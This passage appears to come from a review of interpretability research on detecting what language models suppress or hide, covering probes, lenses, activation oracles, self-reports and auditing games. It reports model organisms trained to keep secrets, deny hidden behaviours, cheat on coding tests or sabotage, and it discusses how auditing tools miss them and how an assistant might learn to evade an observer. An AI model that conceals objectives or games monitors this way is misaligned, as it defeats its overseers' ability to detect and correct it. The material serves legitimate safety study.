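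They trained a probe for each concept on separate sentences, with near misses among the negative examples. The probes read the last token and had an average AUC of 0.86. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows only that the probes work. To test for suppression, they ran the probes on the prompts, excluding cases in which the model named the forbidden concept anyway. The table gives average probe scores at the layer where "do not mention" differed most from "absent".

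| Tokens read | Layer | Absent | "Do not mention" | "Include" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

At the last token, the difference faded in deeper layers. With the average over all tokens it stayed high through nearly the whole model.

The prompts that forbid the concept contain its name, though, unlike those where it is absent. At layer 0, the average score for the concept's own tokens was already 0.80 for prompts that forbade the concept, the same as for prompts that asked for it, and 0.22 for prompts where it was absent. The model has not processed anything by then, and an activation holds little more than the identity of its token, so the probe was probably detecting the word.

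Word order may explain the result at the last token. In the study's example, the instruction that forbids the concept ends with it ("Do not mention white bear"), while the instruction that asks for it does not ("Include white bear in the description"). This would explain why asking for the concept produced a score no higher than leaving it out.

The researchers addressed this objection with the prompts that described the concept without naming it. At layer 32, the last in the model, these prompts scored 0.67, compared with 0.14 for prompts in which the concept was absent, so the signal does not require the word itself. It could still come from other words, because "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" contains several associated with polar bears. When the researchers repeated the test on Mistral 7B, the difference was largest at layer 0, where the model had not yet combined the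 words into a description.

The study also reports that forbidden concepts leak into the model's replies. On a measure of similarity in meaning, replies to the forbidding prompts scored 0.285 and replies to the absent prompts 0.273, but replies scored 0.297 when the prompt forbade something unrelated. Some of those last replies named the concept, which raises their average, but some replies to the absent prompts named it too. The small increase from 0.273 to 0.285 may therefore come from having any prohibition in the prompt.

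In most comparisons, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it and much harder when it was absent. The study therefore does not find the full white bear effect. The researchers call their evidence correlational and leave open whether the model uses the remaining signal to follow the instruction.

### Copying a sentence without thinking of a bridge

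Gurnee and colleagues ran a related experiment with the Jacobian lens, which needs no training examples for each concept. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while either thinking or not thinking about a named concept. The 40 concepts were 30 famous names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and 10 common nouns. They gave the same task to the base model, which is Sonnet 4.5 before post-training. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, so the output was the same in every trial.

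The researchers counted a word as present if it reached the top five of the readout at any token of the copied sentence, in any layer from 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

| Word in the readout | Post-trained, "don't think" | Base, "don't think" | Either model, "think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | nearly every trial | nearly every trial | nearly every trial |
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
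| "damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

This way of counting gives every word many opportunities to appear by chance, but chance cannot explain the failure words, because none appeared under the same rule when the model was told to think about the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues speculate that "damn" and the failure words are a sign that the post-trained model tracks its own state and detects that it has not kept the concept out. They have not shown that the failure to suppress the concept causes these words, and the instruction alone might cause them. Comparing trials in which suppression worked with trials in which it failed would help to settle the question, but suppression almost never worked.

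### Is it suppression or just a mention?

Both experiments put the forbidden concept into the prompt, so the natural comparison is a prompt that names the concept and asks for nothing. The white bear study has no such condition, because its "include" prompts tell the model to use the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested it separately, on copying tasks in which the concept was either an item from a category, such as a fruit, or the result of a small calculation. They compared four kinds of prompt:

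- With a bare mention, the concept came top of the readout somewhere in most trials.
- An instruction to concentrate on the concept raised this rate only modestly.
- An instruction not to think about it left the rate at about the level of a bare mention.
- A statement that the concept was irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below a bare mention, in every model tested.

The trace of a forbidden concept is therefore about what one would expect from naming it, which does not show that the model is holding back something it would otherwise say. Telling the model that the concept is irrelevant also names it, but lowers the signal. So the readout depends on what the model is told to do with a word, not only on whether the word is present.

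Nanda and two colleagues repeated the instruction test on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with what he calls "moderate success". He found it surprising that such instructions work at all and has no good explanation for how they do. The team could not replicate other parts of the original work, on planning rhymes and doing arithmetic. He says this could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

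A concept can also be active without appearing in the prompt and still not be suppressed. Nanda gives the example of a model that, on reading the name Michael Jordan, seems to look up facts such as basketball and Chicago before later text determines which are needed. Most of these facts never reach the output because they turn out to be irrelevant. Evidence of suppression should therefore show that the model would normally express the concept in that context and that something, such as an instruction or training, prevents it from doing so.

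### Does the model use what the readers find?

The earlier comparison of probe features showed that a probe can recover information that has little effect on what a model does. The Jacobian lens is less prone to this problem because J measures effects on the output. But J is an average over other texts, so it may not hold for the text in question. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats its own Jacobian lens readouts as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

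To find out, researchers have to change the activation. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before Claude answered. When they replaced the Soccer direction with the one for Rugby, Claude answered "Rugby".

They then tested whether swapping any direction linked to a concept would have the same effect. They split each concept's overall direction into a part that can be built from a few Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens therefore captures a small part of the representation, but that part strongly affects what Claude reports.

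*JLence* found weaker evidence in smaller models that the lens directions matter more than random ones. Removing 40 directions derived from the lens in Gemma 2 9B cut performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing random directions cut it by 31.8%. *JLence* also used a simpler method than the original to choose the directions, so model size may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

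### What a missing word can mean

A Jacobian lens readout can miss a concept that the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences in the past tense. The score from a tense probe adjusted to ignore the lens directions rose by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. Conversely, when they told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose in the lens readout while the score from a similar probe for Python code barely changed.

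The probe seems to respond to properties of the text itself, and the lens to concepts the model is ready to talk about. Each can miss what the other finds. This matters for withheld content because a habit that training has made automatic may never take a form the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on the lens alone for monitoring.

The vocabulary also limits what the lens can read. The derivation in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the lens scores a token by comparing the activation with a direction for that token. A concept that takes several tokens has no direction of its own. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the researcher has to put together. Barez and colleagues list this first among the lens's limitations. The logit lens has the same problem because it ranks the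 same vocabulary.

Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this problem by finding a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, however many tokens the word has. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it, averaged the model's activations at that point, and corrected for what all the words have in common. These directions did recover "blackmail". On reasoning problems whose hidden step was one to four tokens long, they worked about equally well at every length, while the ordinary lens got sharply worse as the words got longer. However, the new method sometimes gives the final answer instead of the hidden step, as the tuned lens does, and researchers still have to choose the words in advance.

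Researchers who search a readout for particular words also have to choose which words to include, and that choice can determine the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a specially trained model would produce a known marker. The median AUC was 0.531 with the standard readout, close to guessing, and 0.717 with an extended word list.

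### Guarding against false positives

A long list of words can lead to false positives, since a person who expects deception will probably find something suspicious in it. Common tokens can also rank highly without being related to the concept. In the GPT-2 replication, a constant added to every readout correlated at 0.66 with token frequency in ordinary text. In one variant, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top tokens were commas, spaces and similar filler.

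*Silent Dissent* (2026) has a simple control for this. It studies AI agents that give up their own answer when other agents disagree, and asks whether the fact behind the original answer is still active. Its score is

share of readouts with the original item in the top 100 − share with an unrelated control item in the top 100

An item that ranks highly only because the lens tends to rank words of that kind highly should add about equally to both shares. The researchers also dropped any token that appears in two items. For Gemma, they refitted the lens on the instruction-tuned model because the published lens was fitted on the base model, and post-training could have changed the later layers that J approximates.

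Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives and miss important things, even with controls. He would use it to find possible explanations for a model's behaviour, which then need to be checked with other methods. Anthropic has already used it this way in safety audits. Nanda thinks sparse autoencoders probably capture more of the important concepts, but also many more unimportant ones. He considers the Jacobian lens easier to build and says it takes fewer resources; his team's version used only 25 text samples.

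When none of these tools finds a concept in a model's activations, someone may have deliberately hidden it, because a model can be trained so that such tools fail.

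## Can a model describe hidden activations in plain language?

A probe tests for one concept at a time, and a lens gives a list of words that someone still has to interpret. Researchers have trained some language models to describe activations in ordinary English instead. Sometimes a second model writes the description, and sometimes researchers ask the model being studied about its own internal state. These descriptions are easy to read but hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what the activation represents.

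### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one for each of four models, including Qwen3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, by further training a copy of each.

Suppose researchers want to ask about three activations that the original model, called the target, computed while reading a film review. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle starts processing the prompt as usual. After its second layer, the researchers add one target activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

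new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the result the same length as the oracle's activation h. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), the oracle's activation becomes (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle's remaining layers process this new activation together with the words of the question, but the oracle never receives the film review.

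The training data consists of about one million examples with known answers. In some, the target has hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle must describe the target's tone. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Any text can supply these last examples because they need no labels. Training the Qwen3 8B oracle took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

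All of these activations come from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracle, without retraining it, on fine-tuned copies of that model, which had been trained further on a narrower set of data. In one test, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave the oracle the activations from the sentence "My name is", followed by one of the names, and asked it for facts such as the person's favourite food. The text contained only a name, so the oracle could not get the answer from it.

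The oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the Claude oracle answered 35%. The scores may be low partly because the facts were not firmly represented in the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but did little better than chance when the same questions had yes-or-no answers.

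### Poor calibration and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether there is another way to tell good answers from bad ones. Four oracles had to name a secret word that the target models had learned to hint at but never say. The table shows how well different confidence measures separated right answers from wrong ones.

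| Measure of confidence | AUC across the four oracles |
|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the word it answered with | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability when choosing from a list of the 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number was no better than guessing, and Gemma 2 9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Choosing from the list also raised that oracle's accuracy from 22% to 59%. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and the oracles often wrote something generic like "secret" or "password". An oracle can therefore contain information about the secret that its answer leaves out, which is the problem it was supposed to solve in the target model.

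Someone looking for an unknown secret has no list of possible answers to choose from. They can still sample an oracle repeatedly, but it can make the same mistake many times, so agreement between samples doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Free-text answers may also be too vague to be right or wrong. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier work by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found that about half of an oracle's answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

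In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle did worse when it was trained on activations from the model under suspicion. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained new oracles on those copies. On models that gave hints freely and whose fine-tuning included no ordinary conversations, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The gaps were smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret, which all the oracles read less accurately.

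The oracles still had the information. A probe could recover the secret word from an oracle's own late activations, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the right answer more likely again. When Bersia and Gaintseva used a target with two secrets, the "leaf" oracle assigned "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. My best guess is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret as background noise, because it was present throughout training but the questions were not about it. The experiments do not test this explanation.

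### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle depends on someone asking the right question, and its training needs examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder needs neither. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it at Anthropic from two models that both start as copies of the target:

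- The verbaliser receives an activation h, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and turns it back into a vector, AR(z).

Training tries to make the rebuilt vector match the original:

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here E means the average over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbaliser might write. The idea is that a description which leaves out something important will lead to a poor reconstruction. Researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained:

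variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ E‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that produced h̄ for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

In an invented example, two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have an average of (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor rebuilds them as (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the squared error for each is 0.32 and the variance explained is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. If it rebuilds them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the error falls to 0.18 and the variance explained rises to 0.64.

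Training has two stages. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model reading each text would be attending to, and record the target's activation at the cut. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

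The second stage drops the summaries. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. Ordinary training cannot pass the error back through the choice of words, because the verbaliser samples each word at random from its probabilities. Meanwhile, the reconstructor is trained on the new descriptions. Variance explained rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

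The loss does not require descriptions to make sense to a person. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To check whether the finished versions used a private code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

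The method needs a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Writing hundreds of tokens about every activation also becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### How truthful are the descriptions?

The descriptions often include made-up details. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the descriptions correctly mentioned a rabbit but also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

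Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by using Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims about the input text from descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, for example, a description might get the dynasty right but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

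These checks work because the verbaliser's claims can be compared with the text. A claim that the model suspects a trick can't be checked this way, and the same rules of thumb may not apply to it. Neighbouring activations have much in common, so the verbaliser could repeat the same wrong inference at each of them. Good reconstruction doesn't prove the claim either. If the verbaliser wrote "the model is suspicious" whenever it received a certain pattern, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild that pattern from the phrase, even if the pattern had nothing to do with suspicion.

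The warm start adds to this concern. Claude Opus 4.5 never had access to the activations and was instructed to imagine what a model reading the text would be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also point out that the verbaliser is a capable language model and could infer things that the activation does not contain.

Claims about a model's beliefs therefore need outside evidence, which the researchers found in one case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For one prompt it answered in Russian, the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and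 found such examples.

Another case received only partial support. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out 491 before using the tool. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features supports the part about arithmetic but provides little evidence about deception.

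Other evidence is less direct. Steering with an edited description has changed the model's output in some tests, and references to being tested appear less often in descriptions when researchers make a test more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming them by other methods.

Unprompted descriptions have one advantage over an oracle's answers, because a question's wording can't influence them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

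### Asking the model about itself

Asking the target model what is happening inside it would be simpler, but models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about inner life, so they can produce a convincing report that is not based on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) addressed this by putting a known concept into the activations and checking whether the model's report changed.

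For one concept, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector while it processed the question and replied. Claude Opus 4.1 said that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no injection, the production models never reported one. (Zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.)

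The model reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. Lindsey's experiment with prefills also suggests that Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text. When he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" at the start of Claude's reply, Claude later called it an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended.

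Lindsey claims little more than this. He thinks the model may have invented details such as the thought feeling "overly intense", and he has not directly shown that the model represents the fact that it is having a thought. Macar, Yang and colleagues also report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found the ability was strongest when the model was acting as a post-trained assistant.

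A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context, but the logit lens showed signs of detection in the residual stream. These signs weakened in the last few layers. When the researchers gave the model accurate information about how a model might introspect, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

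### Other explanations for the reports

Injecting a vector disturbs the model, and the disturbance might simply make it more likely to say "yes". Ordinary steering could then explain why it names the right concept, since adding a concept's vector tends to make the model talk about that concept. The lack of false alarms in control trials does not rule this out, because those trials involve no disturbance. A better control is to inject the concept while asking an unrelated factual question and see whether "yes" becomes more likely there too. *Introspection or entropy?* uses this test on open models and concludes that they do not meet its conditions for introspection.

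Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether something had changed in their computation, and compared real changes with sham ones. The AUC was 0.5007, almost exactly chance. In the two models where Ferrara tested a linear probe, it detected the changes from activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes got all 100 real and all 100 sham trials right. The information was therefore available, but the untrained models did not put it into their answers. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, always gave the same answer but was less confident in it after a real change. The largest model had 15 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about Claude.

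Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one.

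*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of concept injection research and repeats the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection. He also examines how models' answers relate to their denials that they have mental states. Such denials can distort the results. A model that has learned to say it has no thoughts may deny an injection it detected, but the same habit would also keep its false-alarm rate low. In Lindsey's experiments, for example, some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained not to refuse did better.

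Shiller does not think the question is settled. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can inspect, and he argues that those developers must now show that their models differ from the open models.

### Training a model to report on itself

If models do not report on themselves reliably by default, developers could train them to. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B a new role called the observer, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. Some training questions are about what the assistant will do next, and the researchers get the answers by sampling its responses. Others are about a trait, such as a persona, that they gave the assistant in instructions hidden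 from the observer.

They then tested whether the observer could identify behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The researchers tested whether sharing the assistant's weights helps by training two larger models from other families on the same questions. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of sharing weights, because an outside model without this training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcript. The observer's advantage also disappeared when the methods reasoned before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the outside model 0.822.

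Even if shared weights do give the observer an advantage, that would not show that it reads the assistant's internal states. The researchers note that it may only have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found a similar ambiguity when they trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer, so a model could be confident about a mistake it makes every time.

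Observer training unexpectedly made the assistant easier to question directly, raising the AUC for simply asking it from 0.776 to 0.892. The two roles therefore affect each other, and a misaligned assistant might also corrupt its observer. For this reason, the researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could teach the assistant to evade the observer. They have not yet tested the observer on models with deliberately hidden objectives.

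## How often do these tools uncover secrets planted on purpose?

When a tool suggests that an ordinary model is hiding something, researchers usually cannot check, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. Instead, they train a known secret or flaw into a model (a "model organism") and test whether an investigator can find it. This test, called an auditing game, lets them count misses as well as hits.

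Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes two problems with human investigators. People who have learned a model's secret cannot repeat the investigation, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Most recent studies therefore use language models as investigators, since they can repeat the task any number of times with no memory of the answer. Success rates in these studies range from about 1% to 98%, depending on both the tool and how the researchers planted the secret.

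### A word, an instruction and a gender

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of secret-keeping model, including the one that acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it:

- The secret-word model, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
- The encoded-instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives a question along with an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random characters. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but does not reveal it.
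- The user-gender model learned the gender from 500 example answers.

Like the user-gender model, the other two used their secrets about as well as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt.

The investigator was a smaller language model that knew what type of secret to look for. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model, usually with the output of one tool, and had one guess at the word or gender. For the instruction, it had five guesses, and GPT-4 scored the closest one for similarity from 0 to 100, so that column of the table shows average scores rather than success rates. Random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time.

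| Prompts | Investigator receives | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Exchange only | 42% | 24 | 52% |
| Ordinary | + logit lens words | 84% | 19 | 68% |
| Ordinary | + words most similar to the activation | 85% | 49 | 56% |
| Ordinary | + sparse autoencoder descriptions | 62% | 20 | 85% |
| Direct questions | Exchange only | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Direct questions | + logit lens words | 4% | 21 | 66% |
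| Direct questions | + words most similar to the activation | 3% | 52 | 58% |
| Direct questions | + sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1% | 26 | 87% |
| Direct questions | + prefilled reply | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| Direct questions | + model writes the user's turn | 7% | 97 | 98% |

For each of the three secrets, at least one white-box tool helped a lot on ordinary prompts, but no tool worked well on all three. Someone auditing a real model would not know in advance which tool to trust.

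The improvement might have come from the prompts themselves, since any model's activations contain words related to the conversation. To test this, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original models, which had no secret. The investigator then did no better than chance on gender, and logit lens words cut its success on the secret word from 42% to 19%. On the encoded instruction, one tool still gave a small gain, from 24 to 27, because Llama can already decode some Base64. Most of the useful signal therefore came from the planted secret.

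On direct questions, the two black-box methods at the bottom of the table scored above 90 for the instruction and the gender. The second works like a prefill, except that the model continues the user's next message. But success depended on the exact wording. When Cywiński and colleagues tried ten prefills on a separate set of gender questions, success ranged from 45% to 88%, and they used the best one for the main test. They could choose it because they knew the answers, so an investigator who doesn't know the secret couldn't choose a prefill this way.

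Almost no method revealed the secret word when the model was asked for it directly. A model can refuse without working out the word, so the word may not be in its activations at that point. Training had also strongly suppressed the English word, and prefills worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language.

The secret word was far easier to find from the hints. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment, with 20 secret words, in which a second model read the hints. The second model named the right word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the secret-word models, while the logit lens's top word was right for 35%. Secret words are useful for testing whether a tool can read a hidden concept, even though they can be found from the hints without one.

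### When training gives the secret away

The first draft of the study with three secrets contained a mistake that made white-box tools look much better at uncovering the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the word and gender models only on data about the secrets, which biased the models' activations towards them. In the corrected version, they added ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn that taught the secret.

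Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong such a bias can be. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

When Minder and colleagues turned δ into words for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top-ranked word was "Culinary", even though the texts had nothing to do with what the model had learned. Adding δ to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions made it write about recipes.

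They then gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5, which had to work out what 33 models had been trained to do. With five questions to each model, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. An investigator with 50 questions but no access to δ identified 39%.

Minder and colleagues think this trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. Their evidence is that replacing the part of the activation along δ with its value from before fine-tuning made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

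Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. However, some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. So a tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may be detecting a side effect that is mostly absent from commercial models.

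### Fifty-six models that do not confess

For *AuditBench*, a larger benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the training method to see how much it matters. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees, need a specific situation.

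The researchers taught models 14 behaviours, each in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 fictional documents about a model with that behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate replies that reveal nothing or by doing this and also penalising confessions. Every combination of behaviour and training methods gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary that, before this second stage, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9%. The method with penalties cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

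The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration and made ten guesses at the end of each run.

| Tool added to plain chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
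| Writing the user's turn, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefills, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. These methods gave no benefit when the agent had to write the inputs itself. Part of their lead over white-box tools may come from the helper, since most of those tools returned results only from a fixed set of 50 prompts.

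White-box tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and whose secrecy training involved only imitation. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same secrecy training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models whose secrecy training also penalised confessions, white-box tools did three to four percentage points worse than plain chat.

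The success of black-box tools also depended on the training method. Having the model continue raw text revealed the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, probably because such a model can reproduce something like its training documents. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

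*AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, because a run counts as a success if any of its ten guesses is right. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a smaller test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, nobody had trained these three models to hide what they were doing.

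### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

Agents often left a useful tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. This is why a tool that automatically tries many inputs helped so much.

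Tools could also mislead the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program that focuses on scenarios such as sabotage, also misled agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. They found the behaviour in 30.9% of runs, below the rate for plain chat.

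Even with good evidence, the agents still had to think of the right explanation, which is much harder than recognising that evidence fits a known behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

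The gap closes in some cases. One of the easier models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to particular laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with prefills from a helper model. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance.

### A hidden objective behind dozens of habits

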